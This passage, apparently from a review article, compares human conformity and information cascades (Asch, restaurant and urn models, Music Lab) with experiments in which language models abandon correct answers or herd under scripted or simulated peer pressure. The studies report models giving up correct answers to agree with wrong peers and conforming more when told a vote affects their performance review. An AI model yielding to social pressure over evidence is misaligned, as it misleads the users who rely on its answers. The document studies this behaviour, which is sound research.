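Differences between the models may explain part of this disagreement. Hussain and Nielbo's models had at least 14 billion parameters. In Soffer's experiment, the models that conformed more with an ally had 3 to 14 billion parameters, while all four models with 27 billion or more conformed slightly less with one. Group size may also matter, because one dissenter is a larger share of a small group. Hussain and Nielbo's unanimous group had four members and Soffer's had seven.

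In one test by Weng and colleagues, six peers were right in the earlier rounds and wrong in the last, and Qwen2-72B gave up 30.0% of its correct answers. The share rose to 39.9% when one of the six dissented in every round, and so was wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last. They suggest that a single dissenting opinion made conformity worse, but their design allows a simpler explanation. A model that had followed the discussion had good reason to trust the other five peers and distrust the dissenter, who had been wrong until then.

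### Why models conform

Models conform more when they are unsure. For each question, Zhu and colleagues measured the probability a model gave its own answer before it saw any others. In the four models they tested, this probability was higher on questions where the model never yielded than on those where it did. Across 57 subjects, Llama-3-8B conformed more where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78. A good reasoner would show the same pattern, because other people's answers are more useful to someone who knows less. The pattern led to errors here only because the peers were always wrong.

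Guessing adds to the effect. Experimenters usually keep only the questions that a model first gets right, but on a multiple-choice test some of those answers are lucky guesses. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that guesses made up about 12% of their models' correct answers on a general-knowledge test, and up to 57% on a hard science test. A model that gives up a lucky guess when four peers disagree loses a correct answer that it had no good reason to keep. But guesses can't explain the whole effect, because even among the answers that models had kept against one wrong peer, 14.7% on the general test and 34.4% on the science test changed when four peers disagreed.

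Another possible cause of conformity is training on people's ratings, which can reward agreement. If this were the main cause, chat models should conform more than base models, which have learned only to predict text. Zhu and colleagues found that chat models conformed less in all four model families they tested, much less in Llama-3 and Gemma-2 and slightly less in Mistral and Qwen2. These families date from 2023 and 2024, however, and training may affect conformity differently in later models.

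Conformity may also come from copying. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so five lines that end in "B" may make another "B" more likely even if the model isn't treating the lines as opinions. Zhu's group found that when Llama-3-8B conformed, it gave a great deal of weight to the repeated answer. When they replaced the list of answers with one sentence from an organiser saying that everyone so far had chosen B, conformity fell substantially, although the votes were the same. But the model now received the votes second-hand, so the reduced repetition may not be the only reason conformity fell.

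*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) separates the effect of repetition from the effect of a group. It inserts the same answer into the prompt the same number of times and changes only who, if anyone, appears to have given it. Any shift in the model's answer that remains when the inserted answer is attributed to nobody can't be a response to a group.

Literal copying is unlikely to fully explain conformity in language models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the components that pass information from one part of the text to another. Seven of its 1,024 heads are general copying heads, which repeat whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. None of the seven is among the ten heads that do most to carry a stated opinion into the model's answer. Those ten also carry an opinion that describes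 the answer without using any of the same words, so the model uses the meaning of what it reads, at least when someone states an opinion.

### Signs of normative influence

None of these explanations involves a wish for approval. An experimenter can test for something like it by changing the consequences of disagreeing while keeping the evidence the same. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

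The prompt described a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display an apple or a banana in a room. It stated that the model privately preferred one fruit and that the few colleagues it had asked all preferred the other. In one version the ballot was secret, and in another everyone would see how each person had voted. Four of the six models voted with their colleagues more often when the votes were visible, even though this visibility is no evidence about the fruit.

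GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. It also conformed more when the colleagues were regular teammates rather than people it would not work with again. Llama-3.1-70B already voted with its colleagues every time under a named ballot, so further pressure could not raise its conformity any further. Llama-3.1-8B didn't conform under any of these conditions. All the models except Llama-3.1-8B also conformed more when their colleagues had seen the room and noted its colours and lighting, an example of informational influence.

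The named ballot is the strongest evidence, because the two prompts differ only in one sentence about who will see the vote. The other conditions are less clear. For example, regular teammates may seem more trustworthy as well as harder to disappoint. The experiment ran 120 repetitions per condition, but five of the six models ran at settings that make them give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, so the repetitions added little and more questions would have been more useful.

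In a related test, the prompt included records of earlier meetings in which others had backed one speaker's proposals. Four of the six models followed that speaker more often than a speaker who didn't appear in the records. The test also compared two strangers, one of whom wore a shirt of the same colour as the popular speaker's. Three models followed the stranger in the matching shirt more often than the other stranger, one did so less often, and two never followed either. These effects are small and mixed, so they are weak evidence that influence spreads through irrelevant traits.

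Bito et al. also recorded how Llama-3.1-70B's internal activity changed when the ballot became public and when the colleagues became better informed. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions. Bito et al. suggest that the model may process the two kinds of conformity differently. But a sentence about ballots and a sentence about wall colours should produce different activity even if the model conforms for the same reason in both cases.

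A model can change its vote without wishing to be accepted. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, attribute such behaviour to an emulated stake, meaning that the model acts as though acceptance matters, out of a habit learned from human writing. On their account, Bito's results show that part of this habit is social, because it responds to how others are said to react. Whether or not the model has anything like a wish to be accepted, a company that tells its models that their votes are public, or that agreement affects their ratings, may get more agreement without getting more evidence.

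### Comparing the human and machine curves

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's average curve, like Asch's, rises and then levels off, although independent opinions should become steadily better evidence as the group grows. One participant had nearly half the effect of ten on the six recent models, whereas one opponent had about a tenth of the effect of a large majority on Asch's students. In Hussain and Nielbo's 23 open-weight models, one wrong peer had about half the effect of four, reversing 11.2% of correct general-knowledge answers compared with 22.8%.

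This difference may come from the tasks. By the odds calculation, a first opponent should matter little to someone who has seen a line clearly and a lot to someone who is unsure. Choosing between "dread" and "anxiety" is more like being unsure. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions and match them for confidence, which these experiments didn't do.

The levelling off is hard to interpret too. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested no group sizes between two and five, so their curve may have flattened at three, as Asch's did, or later. A smooth curve can also result from averaging many sudden jumps at different group sizes. For example, GPT-6 Sol never chose "spectacular" over "breathtaking" when it saw no other answers, but did so 9% of the time after seeing one and 99% after seeing two, which left almost no room for further increase.

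For GPT-6 Sol, the average shift toward the group's answer was smaller with ten participants than with five, for every kind of word that had produced a shift. Perhaps ten identical answers looked contrived, much as Bond suggested that a large and obviously wrong group might make people suspicious, but nobody has tested this explanation. One model moved away from the group, choosing "deserted" over "empty" 43% of the time alone but only 2% of the time after five others had chosen "deserted".

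When a group is divided, the size of the majority's lead also matters. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) gives a formula by De Marzo, Castellano and García for the probability that a model adopts an opinion: ½ × (tanh(βm) + 1). Here m is the opinion's lead as a share of the group, so a 6 to 4 split gives m = 0.2 for the majority opinion. β measures how strongly the model responds to that lead, and tanh is a function with an S-shaped curve.

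List's formula has the same form for someone with no prior view who consults N equally accurate sources, with β = (N/2) × ln(p/(1−p)), where p is each source's accuracy. β should therefore grow in proportion to group size, but in the models it shrinks as the group grows. If the votes are independent, a lead of 60 to 40 is far better evidence than one of 6 to 4, but a model is less likely to follow it. This problem affects narrow leads, whereas at three to one, models reliably follow the majority in groups of any size tested.

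Nearly all these experiments use scripted peers. Soffer and colleagues defend the practice because a model receives every peer's answer as text, so it can't distinguish a scripted answer from a live one. This is a good defence for a single exchange. Scripting also keeps the majority the same for every model, whereas live peers would differ in accuracy and influence one another. But researchers can't use scripted answers to measure how often real agents would agree on the same mistake, and therefore how strongly their agreement supports an answer.

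The students who conformed in Asch's experiments faced people who could think badly of them. Anagnou and Salge point out that the scripted peers in language model experiments are lines of text that can't react to the model. They propose putting the same models into groups whose members can reward or punish disagreement, then removing that ability to see whether the models stop conforming. If the conformity persisted, and had never depended on rewards or punishments within the group, it would have come from the models' training.

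## Choosing in sequence: information cascades

Many students in Asch's experiments suspected that the others were copying the first person to speak. In 1992, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that such copying can start when everyone reasons correctly and wants only to be right.

### Why the third person copies the first two

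Two restaurants, A and B, stand side by side. One is better, and at the outset each is equally likely to be the better one. People arrive one at a time, each with an independent, private tip that is right two times in three. They can see which restaurant everyone before them chose, but not the tips those people had. Anyone who finds the evidence balanced follows their own tip.

A tip for B doubles the odds on B, and a tip for A halves them. The first person follows her tip. The second person follows his too. If his tip disagrees with her choice, the evidence is tied, and he goes with his own tip. Their choices therefore reveal their tips.

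Suppose the first two people both chose B. The third person can work out that both had tips for B, which puts the odds on B at 4 to 1. If her own tip is for A, the odds fall to 2 to 1, which still favours B, so she chooses B whatever her tip is. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her choice. He starts from the same odds of 4 to 1 and also chooses B, as does everyone after him.

This is an information cascade, in which each newcomer rationally ignores a private signal and copies the earlier choices. Once it has started, a thousand people in restaurant B are no better evidence than the first two. The other 998 also had tips, about two-thirds of which pointed to the better restaurant, but nobody can learn what those tips were.

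If the first two people choose differently, their tips cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. A cascade starts as soon as one option leads by two choices (*Social Learning of Ranking*, 2026).

We can calculate how often a cascade is wrong by taking people in pairs. With probability 4/9, both members of a pair have correct tips and start a correct cascade. With probability 1/9, both have wrong tips and start a wrong one. Otherwise their tips conflict, and the next pair starts afresh. A cascade is therefore wrong with probability (1/9)/(4/9 + 1/9), or 20%. Cascades also start quickly, with about 80% of sequences in one after four people and 98% after ten. If tips are right with probability p, a cascade is wrong with probability (1−p)²/(p² + (1−p)²). A longer expression in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) reduces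 to the same formula.

A cascade that is right 80% of the time beats a single tip, which is right 67% of the time. If five people voted without seeing one another's choices, their majority would be right 79% of the time, so a thousand people choosing in sequence do about as well as five voting separately.

The rule for breaking ties affects how often cascades are wrong. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) assumes that people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced. The second person's choice then reveals less about his tip than if he had followed it, and the share of wrong cascades rises from 20% to 29%. Following his own tip would help everyone behind him without making his own choice less likely to be right.

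The third person could help later arrivals too, but only by lowering her own chance of choosing the better restaurant. If her tip is for A, she has a two-in-three chance of being right by copying and a one-in-three chance by following the tip. Following it would reveal her tip to later arrivals, who could not otherwise learn it. She has no reason to accept worse odds for their sake, so the information is lost although nobody has made a mistake. Less may be lost when people can express more than their choice. If each person announced how confident she was, everyone behind her could work out her tip, and the crowd would eventually learn which restaurant was better. Cascades also need not form if some newcomers have private evidence strong enough to outweigh any queue.

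Bikhchandani and colleagues cite evidence that patients waiting for a kidney transplant turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

### Why a small piece of news can end a cascade

The odds behind a cascade never rise above 4 to 1, however solid it looks from outside. Suppose a thousand people have chosen B when a newspaper publishes a review favouring A, and everyone knows that its reviews are right two times in three. The odds on B fall to 2 to 1. If the next person has a tip for A, the odds fall to even, so she follows her tip. One review and one private tip can therefore end a cascade of a thousand people. If her tip is for B, the odds return to 4 to 1 and the cascade resumes.

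If the thousand people had chosen independently, about 667 would have picked the better restaurant and 333 the worse, so the review would have made no practical difference.

A better-informed newcomer can also end a cascade. Someone whose tip is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, which outweigh the queue's 4 to 1, so she should follow her tip however long the queue is. If others know how good her information is, they learn something new from her choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why medical fads can spread among doctors and then suddenly collapse. Cascades are this fragile only if people know how little evidence the crowd's agreement provides.

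### Guessing the urn

In 1997, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published a laboratory test of the model. One urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters picked an urn at random without revealing which. Six participants took turns guessing which urn it was. Each privately saw one ball drawn from the urn, which was then put back, and announced a guess to the group. Participants earned $2 for a correct guess. Each ball had a two-in-three chance of being the urn's more common color, so it was as reliable as a tip in the restaurant example.

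Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier draws made them possible, or 73%, and some settled on the wrong urn. This suggests that people often set aside what they have seen themselves when the earlier guesses outweigh it. It doesn't show that they calculated the odds, because in this design someone who counts her own ball as one vote and goes with the majority makes the same choices as someone who applies Bayes's rule.

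Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, ran another experiment to test whether cascades result from correct reasoning, and found little evidence that they do. The rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than Bayes's rule did.

The best-known evidence that people follow others too seldom comes from *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010), which pooled nearly 30,000 decisions from 13 cascade experiments. For each situation, Weizsäcker used the data to estimate whether a player would have earned more by following the earlier choices or the private signal. This method accounts for the mistakes earlier players sometimes made. When following others was the better choice, most people did not do it. They went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything better than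 even odds would have justified it.

The third person in the restaurant example faces the same odds when her tip disagrees with the first two choices. The average participant would have been undecided at the point where, in theory, everyone starts copying.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, found a flaw in how Weizsäcker estimated payoffs. The estimates reflected how often each urn and each colour of ball had come up, rather than their known probabilities. Many situations occurred only a few times, so luck in the draws could make following others look profitable when no player had reason to expect it to be. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied the method to hypothetical players who were more likely than not to contradict their signal whenever it was probably wrong. The method made these players look biased by putting their threshold at 56% or 66%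 instead of 50%, depending on how sensitive they were to payoffs.

They then repeated the analysis with the known probabilities, on a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people:

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that own signal is wrong at which people switch | 68% | 61% |
| Best choice made when following others pays | 44% | 60% |

The bias remained but was much smaller. People made the best choice 92% of the time when they should have followed their own signal. They earned 93% of what they could have in those cases and 87% when they should have followed others. The same researchers mention their own experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the tendency to favour one's own signal nearly disappeared. These results suggest a mild reluctance to copy others rather than the large one Weizsäcker's figures suggest.

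People show a similar reluctance when they take advice. In a 2000 study by the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger, people estimated the dates of historical events, saw someone else's estimate and then gave a final answer. If two equally accurate people say 1850 and 1870, the best answer is normally 1860, but participants stayed closer to their own first estimates. Yaniv and Kleinberger called this egocentric discounting and suggested that it happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for an adviser's. For example, someone may remember a lesson or a film that supports her date but not know why the adviser chose a different one.

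People would be right to give their own opinion extra weight if their reasons were unusually good, but not just because they can't see the adviser's reasons.

### Treating every choice as a fresh signal

Long runs of agreement would do little harm if people only ever gave others too little weight. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) models the opposite error, in which people give others too much weight. They treat each predecessor's action as if it reflected only that person's private signal, and overlook that the predecessor was also influenced by earlier actions.

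The effect is easiest to see when people announce their odds, because a careful listener can then recover every private signal. Suppose that six people speak in turn. The first two have tips for B and the other four have tips for A, so the evidence as a whole favours A by 4 to 1. A naive person multiplies together all the odds announced so far and then adjusts for her own tip:

| Speaker | Own tip | Odds on B, reasoning correctly | Odds on B, reasoning naively |
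| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | B | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | B | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | A | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 4 | A | 1 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 5 | A | 1 to 2 | 256 to 1 |
| 6 | A | 1 to 4 | 65,536 to 1 |

The naive group becomes more confident in B after almost every tip for A. The second speaker's announcement includes the first tip, and the third speaker's includes both earlier announcements, so in the sixth speaker's announcement the first tip counts 16 times and the sixth speaker's own tip only once. Eyster and Rabin showed that a naive crowd can end up almost certain of the wrong answer even in settings where people who reasoned correctly would eventually learn the truth.

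A naive crowd is also hard to correct. In an ordinary cascade, people know that the odds in favor of the crowd's choice are only 4 to 1, so a good review can change their minds. Someone who reads ten matching choices as ten independent signals thinks the odds are 1,024 to 1, and would dismiss the same review as a mistake.

### Too little weight on one choice and too much on many

Researchers can distinguish rational copying from naive copying by giving people strong private signals. In a rational cascade, people with much better evidence of their own should ignore the crowd, however large it is.

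In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) had seven people guess in turn, with everyone able to see the guesses. Each of the seven also had a private signal that was right two times in three. Another eight people saw these guesses but made their own in private, with signals that were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time. March and Ziegelmeyer estimated that a run of matching public guesses never carried more information than two of the first group's signals, which together give odds of 4 to 1. An 86% signal gives odds of 6 to 1, so anyone who had one should always have followed that signal.

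But the average person with an 86% signal abandoned it once the public guesses against it outnumbered those for it by four or more. People with these signals gave the crowd so much weight that they would have earned more if they had never seen the others' guesses. In the same experiment, people with 57% signals gave too little weight to one other person's guess. They followed a single contrary guess only slightly more often than their own signal, although the reasons for following it were 1.75 times as strong.

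A single rule can produce both errors, making a person look stubborn in a short sequence and gullible in a long one. Suppose a woman treats every earlier choice as half a signal, because she suspects that other people are careless, but counts each choice as independent. Two matching choices move her odds to 2 to 1, when they should move to 4 to 1. Four choices move them to 4 to 1, which happens to be right for a cascade. Ten move them to 32 to 1, although the correct odds are still 4 to 1.

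March and Ziegelmeyer's further experiments suggest that something like this happens, though the error has more than one cause. In one experiment, participants saw earlier players' signals instead of their guesses, so overlooking copying could not explain their errors. They still gave up strong signals too readily, which means part of the error lies in how people combine evidence. In another, the earlier guesses came from a computer that reasoned perfectly, and participants gave up strong signals even more readily. This additional error came from misreading what the guesses revealed.

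When the earlier guesses came from people, participants became more reluctant to follow short runs. They wrongly believed that those people had paid little attention to their own signals. The researchers classed 16% of participants as dissenters, who rely too heavily on their own signals, when the earlier guesses came from the computer, and 49% when they came from people. The share of conformists fell from 44% to 34%. Individuals therefore differ widely in ways that averages don't show, and a group's behaviour may depend on which kind of person happens to choose early.

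This also helps reconcile Weizsäcker's findings with Eyster and Rabin's theory. In most cascade experiments, everyone's signal is about equally good. Once a cascade has begun, a naive person and a correct reasoner both copy, even though the naive person is far too confident. People in these experiments therefore have few chances to copy too much, while copying too little is easy to detect.

### Language models with private signals

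Few cascade experiments on language models have assigned the models private signals. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), models instead chose songs after seeing how often others had recommended them. A taste in songs has no known accuracy, so there is no way to calculate what a model should have chosen.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) is the closest match to the human experiments. It repeats a trading game that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro as the traders. Each trader received a private signal about an asset's value and saw the trading history. Depending on the version of the game, the models traded on their private signal 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46%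 to 51% for the professionals. Cascade trades made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. In their cascade trades, the models ignored their signal and traded against the market trend.

Hansen and Lee's description of the models as more rational than the professionals is only partly right. The models' explanations showed that they relied too heavily on their own signals and overlooked the information in earlier trades. When the researchers added guidance on maximising profit, the models copied earlier trades more often when it was profitable to do so. However, they still missed most of these opportunities and also made more unprofitable cascade trades, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Labels also affected the models' choices, very few of which were rational when a red signal meant that the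 asset was probably valuable and a green one that it probably wasn't, even though the stated probabilities made the colours' meaning clear.

*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) found a similar reluctance to join cascades among language-model agents deciding in turn whether to buy a car. The agents reacted too strongly to private signals that contradicted what they already believed and too weakly to signals that confirmed it. They therefore needed stronger public evidence than a correct reasoner would before they ignored their private signals.

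Other tests give a model a private clue and a few scripted opinions. In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025), nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, made medical, legal and investment decisions after seeing one clue and the views of one to three advisers. Within each task, the clue and each adviser were equally accurate, at 67% in the medical task, 55% in the legal task and 70% in the investment task. When the evidence favoured one answer, the models nearly always chose it. When one adviser's view exactly cancelled the clue, they followed the clue 54% of the time in the medical task, 40% in the legal task and 61% in the investment task.

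The researchers also estimated how much weight the models gave to each source, where 1 is the correct weight. In the legal task, the models gave their own clue a weight of 0.81 and each adviser about 1.55. The researchers interpret this as a sign of something like normative influence when evidence is weak. But the prompts gave the models no reason to seek approval, and the error was small. When the evidence made an answer 65% likely, the models' average confidence in it was 68%. With such weak evidence, a few percentage points of overconfidence are enough to produce a large estimated weight. The study also made the advisers' opinions independent, so there was no copying for the models to detect.

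*Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024) also reports herding, but it doesn't show how a language model would choose by itself. Models such as Mixtral, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o picked out features of online comments and product reviews. A separate program then applied Bayes's rule to these features and to earlier decisions, and chose an action. The program's decisions herded, sometimes on the wrong answer, because it followed the same logic as the diners in the restaurant example. A company that built such a system would still have to deal with cascades.

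Models with private signals therefore don't consistently favour either their own signal or other people's choices. In the legal task they gave each adviser more weight than their own clue, but in the trading game and the car-buying test they were reluctant to abandon their own signal. By contrast, several of the small models in Qu and colleagues' experiments gave up most of their correct answers when six peers disagreed. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but being told how accurate its signal is may give a model a reason to keep its answer that it lacks when it has only its own first attempt. None of these experiments was designed to repeat March and Ziegelmeyer's test by giving a model a strong signal and a long run of copied choices against it, so they don't show whether models recognise that most of the choices in such a run add no evidence.

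## Popularity counts and self-reinforcing choices

In an information cascade, people see each earlier choice and can work out what it reveals, but websites usually show only a total, such as 4,000 downloads or 312 likes. Anyone who chooses an option because of its high total adds to that total, so an option that gets ahead by luck may stay ahead. The total also affects what people look at, because nobody has time to try every option.

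### Music Lab

Measuring how much of a hit's success is luck would require running history several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website called Music Lab. On the site, 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

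The website assigned each visitor at random to one of nine "worlds". In one, the independent world, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero. A song's share of downloads in the independent world measured its appeal, since visitors there couldn't see what others had downloaded.

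The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 1,400 people in the independent world and 700 in each of the others. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the eight worlds that showed download counts.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds with counts than in the independent world. Hashemi and colleagues calculate that the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one song gets all the downloads, rose by 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.31 in the second. Different songs also became hits in different worlds. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues suggest that this unpredictability is why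 experts are so bad at predicting hits. Even someone who knew everybody's tastes could not say which song would get ahead early.

Some of the variation was ordinary sampling noise. The median visitor listened to one song and downloaded none, so by the end an average song had only about 20 downloads in each world with counts. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the independent world into two random halves and compared them. The worlds with counts differed from one another more than the halves did.

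The ranked list had larger effects than the grid, but the counts may not be the only reason. A ranked list puts popular songs where people look first. The visitors also differed, because the researchers recruited them from different parts of another website. In the first experiment 36% were female, compared with 74% in the second. Comparisons within each experiment avoid this problem because the researchers randomly assigned visitors to worlds.

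### Whether better songs recover

A popularity count can influence people's choices without keeping a bad song on top. van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, gives an example with two options. Only 15% of people would choose A if they saw no count, but by chance 95% of the first visitors choose it. Suppose the count pulls the next group of visitors halfway towards that figure, so that 55% of them choose A. The count has raised A's share of new choices from 15% to 55%, but A's overall share still falls. If the two groups are the same size, the count now shows 75% for A. By the same halfway rule, 45% of the third group choose A, and if this pattern continues, A will lose its lead. A's lead stops shrinking only if new visitors choose A at least as often as earlier visitors did.

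Asch's students fell far short of this, giving a unanimous majority's wrong answer 37% of the time. The error would therefore eventually disappear in a long line of such students.

Salganik and Watts tested the point more directly in 2008. In two further Music Lab worlds, they let downloads build up and then inverted the ranking by swapping the download counts of the most and least popular songs, the second most and second least popular, and so on. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, this put the less appealing song ahead. Van de Rijt found that the more appealing song then narrowed the gap in all 20 pairs, and in most of them got more downloads after the swap than the song with the false lead. In the most extreme pair, the former top song got 99 downloads to the former bottom song's 58 among the second half of visitors after the swap in one world, but only 75 to 74 in the other. The experiment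 ended before the recovery was complete.

The original Music Lab worlds showed a similar recovery. Van de Rijt divided each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and measured how closely each half's ranking matched the songs' appeal. The match improved in 15 of 16 worlds. Hashemi and colleagues calculated that the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 with the grid and from 0.58 to 0.66 with the ranked list. Random samples from the independent world, which had no social influence, gave later-half correlations of 0.79 for the grid and 0.75 for the list. The recovery was therefore nearly complete with the grid and less complete with the list.

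The counts may have contributed to this recovery. Van de Rijt suggests that the first visitors, with 48 unfamiliar songs and no guidance, often missed the best ones. Later visitors mostly tried songs that others had liked, which tended to be better, and downloaded the ones they liked themselves. Using the counts to choose what to try did little harm as long as people then judged the songs for themselves.

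This is compatible with the original finding. Salganik's group measured how much a song's share of downloads varied between worlds, while van de Rijt measured whether the songs ended up in the right order. Download counts can make a slightly better song far more popular without putting a worse song ahead of it.

To see a complete recovery, van de Rijt ran a new online experiment in which 5,068 people made seven choices between two options, such as two wallpapers or two ideas for helping the environment. Among participants who saw no counts, 31% to 41% chose the less popular option. Others saw false starting counts that gave this option about 93% of earlier choices. The first 100 of them chose it about half the time, later participants chose it less often, and it lost its lead in all seven cases. Participants earned a dollar whatever they chose, so some may have paid little attention to the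 counts.

The result changed when the less popular option was harder to reach. In another version, each person could choose only between the options that two randomly drawn predecessors had chosen. If both had chosen the same one, the computer recorded that choice automatically. The worse option kept its lead in two of the seven cases. Van de Rijt concludes that bad products stay on top more often because people never come across the alternatives than because they want to follow the crowd.

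### The effect of one arbitrary vote

Outside the laboratory, an early positive vote can have a lasting effect on ratings. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments on a news website over five months. An arbitrary positive vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to add another and raised final ratings by 25% on average. An arbitrary negative vote also attracted further negative votes, but an even larger number of positive votes cancelled them out.

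According to MIT News, positive votes led to herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT or general news. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, suggested that positive and negative votes might have had different effects because the site was generally friendly, and people defended comments that someone had voted down.

A 25% rise is an exaggeration rather than a reversal, so it is compatible with van de Rijt's argument. A comment's correct rating is also hard to determine. A 2014 field experiment by van de Rijt and others suggests that most of the benefit comes from the first sign of support. Projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that received four arbitrary donations attracted about eight times as many further donations as projects that received none. They attracted only about twice as many as projects that received one,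 a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Music Lab with language models

Hashemi and colleagues repeated Music Lab in October 2026 with 168,480 language-model agents, using 13 models. The popularity counts came from the agents' own choices, whereas most conformity experiments on models use scripted peers. Each model had 17 worlds. One was independent and had 1,440 agents. The other 16 had 720 agents each and showed popularity counts, eight with songs in random order and eight with the most recommended songs listed first.

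A music-generating program wrote the 48 songs so that none could have appeared in a model's training data. Each agent received an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw the 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Each recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn.

The researchers used two main measures. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a world's recommendations moved from what the same model recommended without counts. For each song, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its share with counts and its share without them, then averages these logarithms, giving more weight to songs with a larger share in the world with counts:

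D = Σ p(i) × ln(p(i)/q(i))

Here p(i) is song i's share of recommendations in the world with counts, q(i) is its share in the independent world, and Σ is the sum over all songs. If the shares are identical, D is zero. The researchers added half a recommendation to every song's count so that no share would be zero.

Large shifts raise D disproportionately. Suppose two songs each get half of the recommendations in the independent world. A 60–40 split in another world gives D = 0.02, and a 90–10 split gives D = 0.37. The second shift is four times as large as the first, but its D is 18 times as large.

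Unpredictability measures how much the eight worlds differed from one another. For each song, one takes the difference between its shares in two worlds, averages this over all 28 pairs of worlds, and then averages over the 48 songs:

U = (1/48) Σ (average of |p(i, world j) − p(i, world k)| over all pairs j, k)

With counts in random order, the models' average divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab, and with ranked lists it was about four times. These ratios overstate how much further the models moved. Divergence grows roughly with the square of a small shift, so a shift three times as large could give nine times the divergence.

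Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano. The other eight were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next 80B. The non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as much as the reasoning models with random order and 3.2 times as much with ranked lists. With ranked lists, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, diverged more than eight times as much as people.

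With ranked lists, the non-reasoning models had an average unpredictability of 0.029, about ten times the figure without counts and larger than an average song's share of 0.021. So two worlds with the same model and songs had only about 30% of their recommendations in common, compared with 93% for two groups of agents that saw no counts. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people who saw ranked lists, but less predictable than people who saw songs in random order.

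Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether a song's later success followed its appeal or the choices of the first 30 agents. The table shows how strongly its later share correlated with the first 30 agents' choices, and its overall share with its appeal:

| Population | Appeal, random order | First 30, random order | Appeal, ranked list | First 30, ranked list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
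| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |

In Gemma 3 4B's ranked worlds, the first 30 agents' choices determined almost everything that followed. GPT-5's figures are high in every column, but this is because its first agents largely chose the songs that GPT-5 agents choose anyway. The human figure of 0.32 is hard to compare with the others. Thirty Music Lab visitors made only about 36 downloads in total, too few to predict much, whereas 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations.

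The match between popularity and appeal improved over time in 15 of the 16 human worlds, but not reliably in the models' worlds. With ranked lists, the models' average change was close to zero, with the match improving in some worlds and worsening in others. This is partly because models like GPT-5 had little to correct. But that can't explain the result for models such as Gemma 3 4B, whose recommendations had moved far from their own preferences. A longer experiment might still have found some recovery.

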